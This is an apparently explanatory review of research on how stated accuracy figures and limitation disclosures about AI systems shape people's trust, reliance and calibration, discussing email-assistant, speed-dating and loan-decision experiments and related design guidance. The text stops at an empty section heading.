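# How Advance Statements About AI Capability Affect Later Reliance and Oversight

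## What people are told about an AI system, and how reliance on it is judged

People have usually heard something about an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they use it. A vendor quotes an accuracy figure, a manual lists the inputs on which the software fails, a line under a chat box warns of mistakes, or a product name implies that one model is better than last year's. Statements about a system's limits are usually meant to keep people from trusting it too much, but whether they help has to be tested. People who know the limits may make better decisions, following the system when it is right and catching it when it is wrong, or they may just trust all its outputs less, including the good ones.

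*Stated accuracy* is the share of correct outputs that people are told to expect from a system, and *observed accuracy* is the share they see in use. A *limitation disclosure* is a statement, made before use, of where or how a system fails. "This tool misreads handwriting" is a limitation disclosure, while "this tool is 90% accurate" is only a stated accuracy. Some of the people who receive such statements are *overseers*, whose job is to notice and correct a system's failures. They often work for a *deployer*, an organisation that uses a provider's AI system. *Trust repair* is anything said or done to restore trust after a failure, such as an apology, an explanation or a promise.

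Much of the recent research on "AI disclosure" studies how people react to learning that somebody used AI at all, which is a different matter from how statements about an AI's capability affect reliance on it. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments on such reactions by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, and clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed using it. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, for instance by saying that a human had reviewed the output. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a later paper by Schilke and Reimann, attributes the drop to a loss of legitimacy, because the work comes to look less typical of the job,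 less committed and less authentic. However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that only some disclosures of AI use reduced trust.

These results concern trust in the person who used the AI, as Schilke and Reimann point out. Disclosing that someone used AI is easily confused with describing how well the AI works. A patient who is told that a radiologist used software learns something about the radiologist, whereas a radiologist who is told that the software misses hairline fractures knows when to look again. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, a comparison of Denmark and Romania, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) treat the transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act as one tool for matching trust to what AI can reliably do. That seems optimistic where the duty is only to reveal that AI is involved, because readers can't work out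 from a label reading "written with AI" how often such texts are wrong.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Both cases appear in Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

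Lee and See define *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as adopting the system's advice or leaving its output unchecked. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 1,156 articles, notes that people can also rely on a system they trust little or not at all, and gives this as a reason to keep the two constructs separate.

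*Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Older work on automation calls these misuse and disuse. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a stricter definition, used by some researchers, which requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will seldom go wrong, but under this definition they are merely complying and have not shown any skill in relying on it.

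*Calibration* is how closely trust or reliance matches what the system can do. It can be measured overall or case by case, and the two are often confused. Suppose a translation program is good at French weather reports, poor at Finnish contracts, and moderately good on average. Someone who trusts it moderately for everything is well calibrated overall, but trusts it too little for the weather reports and too much for the contracts. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity, because it reflects the system as a whole and not its separate functions. They also distinguish resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability barely changes the person's trust.

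### Why a questionnaire cannot show calibration

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I can trust the automated detection system". If a warning lowers the average answer from 5.5 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, that could be an improvement or a loss, depending on how good the system is. The ratings don't measure the system's accuracy, and a rating of 4.5 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of correct outputs. Researchers could ask people to estimate that percentage instead, but even people who estimate it correctly might accept incorrect outputs and reject correct ones.

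People's reliance on an aid can also change while their trust ratings stay the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings showed no significant change in either group. However, their willingness to switch to the aid's answer rose in the first group and fell in the second. This effect, which ratings alone would have missed, was modest, as the difference between the two trends was significant but neither trend was significant alone.

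Trust scores carry some information about behaviour. In *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of .425), with trust accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement. They also used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −.29). One participant who did not trust the system "had to check what it claimed". A lower score may well go with more checking, but it does not measure whether that checking catches errors.

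How often people agree with an AI is also a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately, because agreement rises both when they accept more good advice and when they accept more bad advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure reliance better. In most of them, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again, which lets researchers calculate two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer, because a final answer that matches both reveals little about how the person weighed the advice. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, many of them on tasks outside their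 expertise, so the results still provide little evidence about professionals.

### Two predictions about what expectations do

The best-known account of how advance statements work comes from marketing. Richard Oliver published on expectations and product ratings in 1977, and in 1980 Oliver, in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, set out a model in which satisfaction depends on what a customer expected and on the gap between that expectation and what followed. The gap goes by the name of *disconfirmation*:

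disconfirmation = experienced performance − expected performance

People are pleased when something turns out better than they expected and disappointed when it turns out worse. Oliver's evidence came from a two-stage field study of people who did or did not get a flu inoculation. The information-systems researcher Anol Bhattacherjee applied the idea to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001), with a survey of online-banking customers. In his *expectation-confirmation model*, people intend to keep using a system if they are satisfied with it and find it useful. Their satisfaction depends on how useful they find the system and whether it lived up to their expectations. According to Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a reference article on the model, satisfaction affects the decision to continue more than usefulness does.

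The model seems to favor understating an AI system's accuracy. If software is right 80% of the time, users told to expect 90% meet a shortfall of ten points, while users told to expect 70% get a pleasant surprise of the same size. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested the model on an email assistant and lists three sources of such expectations: what other people say about a system, what a user understands of how it works, and first-hand experience. An advance statement works through the first and sometimes the second. Newcastle University's article records the criticism that some users stay dissatisfied even when a product beats their expectations, and that expectations change with use, although the original theory treats them as fixed.

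A rival prediction is that people see what they were told to expect, so a flattering description leads users to rate the performance itself more highly and see no shortfall. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. Participants solved word puzzles, and some of them falsely believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, for instance by analysing their webcam image. This belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, and their expectations remained higher after the task. In the second experiment, with 100 participants, people also rated their performance higher when they thought the AI was helping, although their error rates did not differ significantly.

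In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), participants heard that a fake AI system would make them perform poorly, and they still performed better and responded faster. This is a problem for the rival explanation that people simply see what they are told, because the negative description should then have produced poor results. Apparently the belief that an AI was helping mattered more than the description of it, so a sentence of warning may not cancel a favourable prior view.

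Both predictions can hold, over different ranges. High expectations improve perceived performance but also raise the standard it is judged against, so the same announcement can both raise and lower satisfaction. According to the *assimilation-contrast* model, people shift their judgement towards the promise when the gap between promise and experience is small, and exaggerate the gap when it is large. *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (2014) compared six such models using data collected from 1,113 people at two points around the introduction of new software, and assimilation-contrast explained the results best. An earlier consumer study, *Consumer Dissatisfaction* (1973), found that promising far too much can leave a product with worse ratings than promising somewhat less. Gross exaggeration may therefore backfire even where mild exaggeration does not. In *Rating the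 Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that using language models narrowed the gap in impressions but did not close it.

Both accounts also need the user to have some experience of how well the system performs, which users of AI advice often lack. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued either always for the correct answer or always for a wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so five conversations with a model that was always wrong had taught them nothing useful about it. When users never discover an error,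 it cannot disappoint them, and the advance statement may be their only information about the system's reliability.

The expectation-confirmation model predicts satisfaction and continued use, but not whether people follow a system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. A user can be satisfied with a system and keep using it for years while accepting all its mistakes. A modest announcement that prevents disappointment may therefore be good for the vendor and kind to the user without improving the user's decisions.

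### An example with easy and hard cases

For example, a person might classify cases with help from an AI. Half the cases are easy, and on these the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 75%. On the other half, which are hard, the AI is right 50% of the time and the person 70%. In each case the person either adopts the AI's answer or decides alone.

| What the person does | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
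|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides alone | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Always follows the AI | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Rejects the AI at random half the time | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Follows the AI on easy cases, decides alone on hard ones | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The third row shows what a general warning might produce. The person becomes more sceptical without knowing which cases warrant it, and accuracy stays at 72.5%. The result in the fourth row requires a disclosure of limitations that identifies the hard cases, and accuracy is ten percentage points higher with the same AI and the same person.

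The pattern holds for any degree of scepticism. Let *p* be the share of easy cases in which the person follows the AI, and *q* the share of hard cases. Accuracy on easy cases is then 75 + 20*p* and on hard cases 70 − 20*q*, which average to

accuracy (%) = 72.5 + 10(*p* − *q*)

Only the difference between *p* and *q* matters, so a warning that lowers both by the same amount doesn't help. A truthful accuracy figure doesn't help by itself either. Someone who is told the system is "right 72.5% of the time" and believes that figure is perfectly calibrated about its overall accuracy, but knows no more than before about which outputs to check.

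A study that counted only over-reliance would nonetheless report that the general warning worked. Someone who always follows the AI adopts 27.5 wrong answers in every 100 cases. Rejecting its answers at random half the time cuts that to 13.75, but the person makes another 13.75 mistakes on the rejected cases, so the total stays at 27.5.

Knowing the two kinds of case can add at most ten points here, and that assumes the person recognises a hard case on sight. Someone who sorts four cases in five correctly, and acts accordingly, has *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2 and reaches 78.5%. Scores above 82.5% are also possible. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, at least one of the two is right in about 92% of cases, so a person who could always spot the right answer would score about 92%. No statement made before use could get anyone to that score, because reaching it requires judging each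 output as it comes.

The figures also depend on the person being more accurate than the AI on some kind of case. If the AI's accuracy on hard cases rises to 80% and nothing else changes, always following it gives 87.5%, and rejecting it at random half the time gives 80%. The disclosure that the AI does worse on hard cases is still true, but a person who responds by deciding those cases alone gets only 82.5%. To rely on such a system well, people need to know how its accuracy on each kind of case compares with their own.

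## An email assistant announced as right half the time

Kocielnik and colleagues told people that an email assistant was right half the time, then measured whether this made them more willing to accept it. This statement was true, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used deception to change what people expected of a product, for instance by showing them only good reviews or overstating its features.

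The assistant ran in an imitation of Microsoft Outlook's web inbox. It highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests, and clicking on a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. If it missed a request, the user had to spot it and enter the date and time by hand. In pretests, people expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers wanted it to disappoint most users, so they fixed its accuracy at 50%. Their detection model had classified about 94% of its training emails correctly, so they had to plant the errors themselves. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) points out, in a discussion of imperfect AI, that 50% accuracy amounts to random guessing.

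### What people expected after the introductions

The researchers designed three short introductions to the assistant. The first was a half-filled gauge with the figure 50% and a line of explanation. The second explained that the assistant checks each sentence for phrases typical of meeting requests, and showed its verdicts on four examples, including one where it wrongly classed "Can we discuss in the morning?" as unlikely to be a request. The third was a slider that ran from fewer detections, with some requests missed, to more detections, with more false ones. Only the gauge gave an accuracy figure. The examples came closer to disclosing a limitation, since a careful reader could infer that the assistant overlooks requests with few of the usual keywords.

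For the first study, the researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed the 116 who passed an attention check. Participants tried the assistant on four emails, estimated its accuracy, saw one introduction or a combination, and estimated again. Those who saw the gauge, which showed 50% accuracy, then expected about 68%, significantly lower than the 79% among those who did not see it. They had expected about 77% beforehand, so their estimates moved only a third of the way to the true figure. Perhaps they did not believe that anyone would offer a tool that was wrong half the time.

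The gap between the groups also came partly from the people without a gauge, whose estimates rose from about 74% to 79%. They had all seen the worked examples, so explaining how the assistant works may have made it look more capable, even though the examples included a mistake.

People who saw the examples felt they understood the assistant better (5.90 versus 5.44 on a seven-point scale), and people who had the slider felt more in control of it (5.62 versus 4.67). But nobody had to predict which emails the assistant would get wrong, so these ratings don't show whether the examples taught people where to look for errors.

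### Missed requests and false alarms

In the second study, 400 new participants, of whom 325 passed the attention check, handled 20 emails with the assistant's help. Each person used one of two versions, assigned at random. Both versions were right about ten emails and wrong about ten, but one version's errors were mostly false alarms and the other's were mostly missed requests.

| | False-alarm version | Missed-request version |
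|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other emails left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails highlighted by mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy as users judged it afterwards | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance afterwards (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because practitioners commonly believed that false alarms annoy users more than missed requests do. They attribute the result to the effort of recovering from each error. Users can quickly ignore a wrong highlight, but a missed request forces them to read more carefully and schedule manually.

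That is plausible, but the two versions differed in more than the type of error. The counts imply that 7 of the 20 emails contained real requests in the false-alarm version, compared with 13 in the missed-request version. People with the missed-request version therefore had more meetings to schedule, and they may have rated the assistant lower partly because of the extra work.

The wording of the accuracy question also matters. The scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting", which describes the share of real requests that the assistant catches, not its overall accuracy. The false-alarm version caught 5 of 7 requests, or 71%, and its users' average answer was also 71%. They may have answered the question accurately as it was worded. Users of the missed-request version rated it higher than the 38% of requests it caught.

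*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that the kind of error affects perceived accuracy. Participants saw the output of made-up classifiers that sorted shoppers' sentences by whether the shopper wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on sentences that people find easy, another on difficult sentences, and the third on sentences that could fit either product. The harder a sentence was for people to classify, the less a mistake on it lowered their estimate of the classifier's accuracy. So someone who has been correctly told that a system is 73% accurate may decide that the figure was too high after watching the system fail on easy sentences.

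People may also judge a system on work it was never meant to do. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants rated a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. Although an instruction video had told them that the AI only detected people and could not assess danger, where people were in relation to the tracks influenced the ratings most.

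The email study does not show which kind of error is worse in general. Müller notes that in older automation research, false alarms often harmed trust and performance more than misses did, but that on a railway a miss can lead to a fatal collision, while a false alarm may cause only a delay.

### A smaller drop in acceptance

Kocielnik and colleagues measured acceptance by averaging five ratings, including whether people would use the assistant, whether they would recommend it and whether they found it annoying. They left out everyone who saw a combination of introductions, because those groups already differed in acceptance before the task. Among the rest, acceptance averaged 5.40 with an introduction and 5.25 without one, but the difference was not significant.

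In follow-up analyses of each version, acceptance of the missed-request version was significantly higher with an introduction (5.23) than without one (4.56). Acceptance of the false-alarm version was lower with an introduction (5.57) than without one (6.02), but this difference was not significant, and most of it had existed before the task.

This pattern fits the expectation-confirmation model, in which preparing people for faults should help only if the faults would otherwise disappoint them. Users of the false-alarm version had expected about 76% accuracy and thought they got 71%, so they had little reason to be disappointed. However, the researchers split the results by version after the pooled comparison had shown no effect, and they did not report a direct test of whether the effect differed between versions.

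The introductions also did not make people like the assistant more than they had at the start. Among users of the missed-request version, they reduced the drop in acceptance over the task from 0.81 points without an introduction to 0.29 with the gauge and 0.17 with the slider.

Only the gauge group bears on whether honest accuracy figures help, and it had 16 people for this version. Its advantage over no introduction, at p < 0.1, fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The 18 people with the slider did show a significant advantage, but people can't learn from a slider how often the assistant is wrong, and the researchers don't describe it as changing the version people had been given. The best-supported of the three techniques may therefore have worked by making people feel in control, without adding to their knowledge. The techniques did not differ significantly from one another,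 which is unsurprising with groups this small.

### Acceptance without better decisions

The introductions had no significant effect on how well people did the task or how long they took. Average task scores were 0.91 without an introduction and 0.88 with one. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that expectations had no strong effect on performance. The standard deviations are about 1, which is too large for a proportion of correct answers, so the units are unclear and it is hard to say how large an effect the study could have missed.

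The study did not report how much people relied on the assistant. Its software logged how they handled the emails, so the logs could have been used to count how often someone scheduled a meeting from a false highlight or overlooked a request that had no highlight. Without those counts, higher acceptance is hard to interpret. Two users of the missed-request version might give the assistant the same high rating but use it differently. One might over-rely on it, skipping emails without highlights and so overlooking 8 of the 13 requests. The other might still read every email and save some typing on the five requests it caught.

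The gauge showed 50% in both versions, so users could not learn from it which emails to check. In the false-alarm version, 8 of the 13 highlights were wrong, so it made sense to examine each highlight before clicking. In the missed-request version, 5 of the 7 highlights were right, but 8 of the 13 emails without a highlight contained a request, so it made more sense to read those closely. A sentence such as "this assistant misses most meeting requests" would have been more useful to people with the missed-request version, but wrong for the others. Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to the assistant's value, since software that never highlighted anything would have been right about 13 of the 20 emails in the false-alarm version, or 65%.

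Expectations can affect reliance when people choose between their own answer and an AI's. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, participants who had no information about the AI's accuracy were more likely to switch to its guess if they expected it to be accurate. People doing the email task had less reason to weigh the assistant's judgement against their own, because they could usually tell whether it was right by reading the message.

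The errors also had little consequence for participants, who earned $2.45 for handling messages from an old corporate archive and had no real meetings to miss. They looked at the introductions for about 15 seconds on average. Kocielnik and colleagues say that their findings apply best to casual tools in which the user makes the final decision, and that in areas such as cancer screening the consequences of each error matter more than the effort of correcting it.

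### How design guidance took up the idea

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), presented at the same conference, gives designers of AI products 18 guidelines. The second is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", which means helping users understand how often the system may make mistakes. The team drew the guidelines from 168 existing recommendations in industry guidance, articles and research, not from the email study, although Saleema Amershi and Paul Bennett worked on both papers. They then had 49 design practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 products. This tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant to designers, but not whether following them improves users' decisions. One practitioner's example of the second guideline was a music service's phrase "we think you'll like", which hints at uncertainty but doesn't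 indicate how much.

The engineering advice that followed reflects the email study's results more clearly. In *How to build effective human-AI interaction*, Nushi, Amershi and colleagues warn that perceived accuracy can differ widely from measured accuracy, depending on the types of error and on how designers explain accuracy to users. They also advise against relying on a single score such as "90% accurate". They note that most people don't read documentation and suggest finding other ways to set expectations, such as letting users experiment with a model's settings.

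Microsoft's *Expose system controls* (2021) recommends visible controls to help users learn what a system can do, but cautions that they can also lead people to expect more than it can deliver. That risk would apply to the slider. Microsoft's *Match the level of precision in UI communication with the system performance* (2021) recommends rounded figures or ranges for systems that make mistakes, because overly precise numbers can inflate expectations. Neither page cites the email study, and both cite older research on websites and games for the claim that inflated expectations cause frustration. A companion page on reporting performance describes a common pitfall, which is to give only an overall figure. Microsoft advises designers to cover the conditions and user groups for which a system may do worse.

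The stated purpose of this guidance has widened. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, the current page for the second rule, still says that realistic expectations help keep users from being disappointed and abandoning the product. It also describes the harm that follows when people trust a wrong output or distrust a correct one, and gives the example of judges who use AI in sentencing. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a framework for product teams, makes appropriate reliance the goal. It asks designers to tell users what mistakes to expect and how often, signal when an output needs checking, and make the checking easier. The framework warns that many such measures can backfire, and tells teams to assess them with users, including by measuring how accurately people complete their tasks.

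## Stated accuracy against the accuracy people see

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, measured reliance before and after people learned how well a model was doing. The email study had not shown whether an accuracy figure changes how much people rely on a system, or whether any change lasts once they have seen the system at work.

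In the first experiment, 1,994 people in the United States predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read a profile of one of the two daters, including what that person valued in a partner and how they had rated the other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity. They guessed whether the person wanted to see the other again, saw a machine-learning model's guess, and could then change their answer. Some had read that the model was right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and they saw that figure again with every prediction. Others saw no figure. After the first 20 dates, everyone saw their own score so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group.

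All four stated figures were true. The researchers had built four models and tested each on 500 speed daters whose data had not been used to train it. The models scored from 60% to 95% on that test, but they made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. Any difference in how often the groups followed the advice therefore came from the figure they had read. The design also shows that a true figure from a large test can be 15 or 20 points off for the cases a particular user sees.

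Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the model's. The *switching rate* is how often people changed to the model's answer when their first answer differed from it. The switching rate is the better measure of reliance because it excludes coincidental agreement.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that, before the summary, people given no accuracy figure agreed with the model about 75% of the time and switched about 30% of the time. The rates were much the same for people who had read that the model was 60% or 70% accurate. Agreement was higher, at about 80%, only among those who had read 90% or 95%. The high figures therefore increased reliance, but the low ones did not detectably reduce it below the level among people given no figure.

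After the summary, agreement rose significantly in all ten groups. Switching also rose in all ten, significantly in seven. Each figure had one group with a bonus for correct answers and one without, but the bonus made no difference. The stated figure still had an effect, but a much smaller one. Its share of the variation fell from 6.1% to 1.4% for switching and from 3.6% to 0.7% for agreement. People who had read 60% still switched less than those who had read 90% or 95%, but the 70% group no longer differed significantly from the high groups. He and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the summary cancelled out the effect of the stated figure.

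### People compared the model with themselves

The rise in agreement fits poorly with the idea of disconfirmation. People who had read that the model was 95% accurate learned that it had scored 80%, and then agreed with it more often than before.

Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in an exploratory analysis, and the data best fitted the idea that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) had done at least as well as the model, so almost everyone learned from the summary that the model was better at the task than they were. Two other comparisons fitted less well. If people had compared the model's score with the stated figure, the 90% and 95% groups should have relied on the model less. If they had compared the stated figure with their own score, those who had beaten the stated figure should have relied on the model less. Yet among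 people who had beaten a stated 60% but not the model's real score, switching rose by 15 percentage points without the bonus and by 11 points with it.

The experiment showed both scores on the same screen, so it cannot show how much people would have changed if they had seen only the model's score. It also gave no feedback on individual dates, so people could not learn which kinds of prediction the model got wrong. Feedback after every outcome might have a different effect.

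More reliance probably helped most of these people. Someone who always accepts the predictions of a model that is right 80% of the time would score 80%, while someone who rejects one prediction in five at random would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The study did not report whether people rejected wrong predictions more often than right ones, so it provides little evidence about whether their reliance was appropriate.

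### When the model did badly

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 757 new people, who read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. On the first 20 dates, the model scored 55% for some people and 100% for others. Before the summary, people who had read 90% followed the model more, whichever score it got. After the summary, they still followed it more if it had scored 100%. If it had scored 55%, the 60% and 90% groups no longer differed significantly in agreement or switching (p was about 0.5 for both).

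A third experiment, with 1,042 people, suggests that a small effect can remain even then. People read that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first half. On the second half, it made the same predictions for everyone. People followed the model more on the second half if it had scored better on the first, whichever figure they had read. But people who had read 90% followed it more than people who had read 50%, even after seeing it score 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the effect reappeared because the two stated figures were 40 points apart instead of 30.

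### A simple model of updating

A small calculation helps to show what is odd about these results. Suppose people treat the stated figure as if it were a record of 20 earlier cases, and then see 20 real ones. Their new expectation is the average over all 40:

expected accuracy = (20 × stated accuracy + 20 × observed accuracy) / 40

| | At first | After seeing 55% | After seeing 80% | After seeing 100% |
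|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told 90% | 90% | 72.5% | 85% | 95% |
| Told 60% | 60% | 57.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Gap in points | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Both groups add the same 20 cases to their record, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15 whatever those cases show. This example is an illustration, not a fit to data, and the weight of 20 is arbitrary. If people thought real speed dates were just like those in the test, they should give the stated figure the weight of all 500 test cases, and the gap would shrink only to about 29 points. A weight of 20 means they strongly suspect that the test is a poor guide to real use.

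In the experiment, the gap in behaviour shrank after the summary, as in the table. It nearly disappeared when the model scored 55% but remained clear when it scored 100%.

People may discard a stated figure that experience flatly contradicts, but this explanation works only if they reject overstated figures more readily than understated ones. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20, so people who had read 90% and then saw 55% had good reason to stop believing the figure. People who had read 60% and then saw a perfect score had just as good a reason, because a model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right in only about one in 27,000 sets. If they had discarded the figure, the gap would have closed after a perfect score too.

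Another possibility is that expectations behave roughly as in the table, but people follow a model only if they expect it to be accurate enough. Suppose the accuracy people require is spread evenly between 70% and 100%. After seeing the model score 55%, 8% of people who had read that it was 90% accurate would follow it, and none of those who had read 60% would. After a perfect score, 83% and 33% would follow it. The gap in expectations is 15 points after either score, but the gap in behaviour is 8 points after the score of 55% and 50 points after the perfect score.

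The table is also wrong about people who read a stated accuracy of 90%. It shows them lowering their expectations to 85% after seeing the model score 80%, but in the experiment they agreed with the model more. They may have become less demanding once they knew their own score.

### Confidence scores for each prediction

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same speed-dating task with 1,224 people and measured beliefs separately from behaviour. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model scored 55% or 95% in the first half of the task. Each prediction also came with a *confidence score*, the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction was right. Half of the participants saw only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the other half saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. After each date, participants estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be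 correct.

The table gives the effect of each kind of information on the second half of the task, in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| | Belief that predictions were right | Switching | Self-rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence scores instead of low | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

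Confidence scores had the largest effect on people's estimates but had no detectable effect on what they did. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people used the score as a starting point for their estimates, since both were numbers between 0 and 1. They also suggest that people may change their answer only when their belief in the model's prediction passes some threshold.

Rechkemmer and Yin's data on stated and observed accuracy fit that idea. As in the earlier study, a high stated figure increased switching mainly when the observed accuracy was also high. But they found no sign of this pattern in people's beliefs (p = 0.73). The stated figure raised those beliefs by a similar amount whether the model had scored 55% or 95%, as it does in the updating table. So people seem to depart from the table when they turn a belief into a decision.

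Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behaviour, although it was based on only 20 cases. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will score 70% or less in about one in five sets of 20 cases. People who judge a model by so few cases may therefore give up on a good one or trust a poor one. Both research teams recommend that designers make this uncertainty clear to users.

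The result for confidence scores is less discouraging than it looks. In principle, such scores could help people decide which predictions to check. But each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so comparing the two groups tested whether people rely more on a model that reports higher confidence, not whether they check its low-confidence predictions more than its high-confidence ones. An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues found that people switched to an AI's predictions more often when its confidence was high. The scores in the speed-dating experiment were also not very informative. For three of the four models that Rechkemmer and Yin used, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.3 and not significant, so people lost little by ignoring the scores.

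### Making a 75% figure easier to understand

Accuracy figures may have so little effect because people do not grasp what a percentage means in practice. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve loan applications. Participants saw an applicant's income, credit history and other details, made a decision, saw the AI system's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with a comparison to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the protection that the AstraZeneca vaccine gave against covid.

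Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer. Average final accuracy was 54% with no figure, 55% with the figure and 48% with a comparison. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so all three groups would have done better by always following it.

The choice of comparison did not explain the failure. In a second study, 248 people worked through 12 applications and saw all three comparisons in turn. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (5.1 against 1.7 on a six-point scale), but relied on the system equally with both. In the first study, people who knew the subject of their comparison well found it more useful and felt that they understood the system better, but this did not show in their decisions.

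He and colleagues point out that their null result agrees with the speed-dating study, where only figures of 90% or more had increased reliance. They had deliberately avoided figures that high because near-certainty would have given people an obvious reason to follow the system. The 75% figure may also have given people no reason to act differently because it was close to what they already assumed. People in the email study's pretests expected 75% accuracy from an assistant they had not yet used, although that was a different product.

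He and colleagues favour the explanation that people overrated their own skill. Someone who believes they are right 85% of the time will see little reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, however well they understand that figure. In a pilot, 20 people who tried the same ten cases without advice got only 43% right. He and colleagues connect this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they are doing. They did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so the explanation is untested. The speed-dating study supports it indirectly, since participants followed the model more after seeing their own score beside the model's. Yin and colleagues therefore propose that people try a task alone and learn how well they did before using a model.

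Overconfidence cannot explain all the mistakes in the loan study, however. About half came from rejecting correct recommendations, and the other half came from agreeing with wrong ones. Since the system was wrong in only three cases out of ten, these averages imply that people's final answers matched about two-thirds of its correct recommendations and four-fifths of its wrong ones. Some of the agreement with wrong recommendations was coincidence, because people had already reached the same wrong answer and kept it. Even so, lowering people's confidence in their own judgement would have helped with only half of their errors. To avoid the rest, they needed to recognise when the system was wrong.

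### Recent tests with other tasks and with a language model

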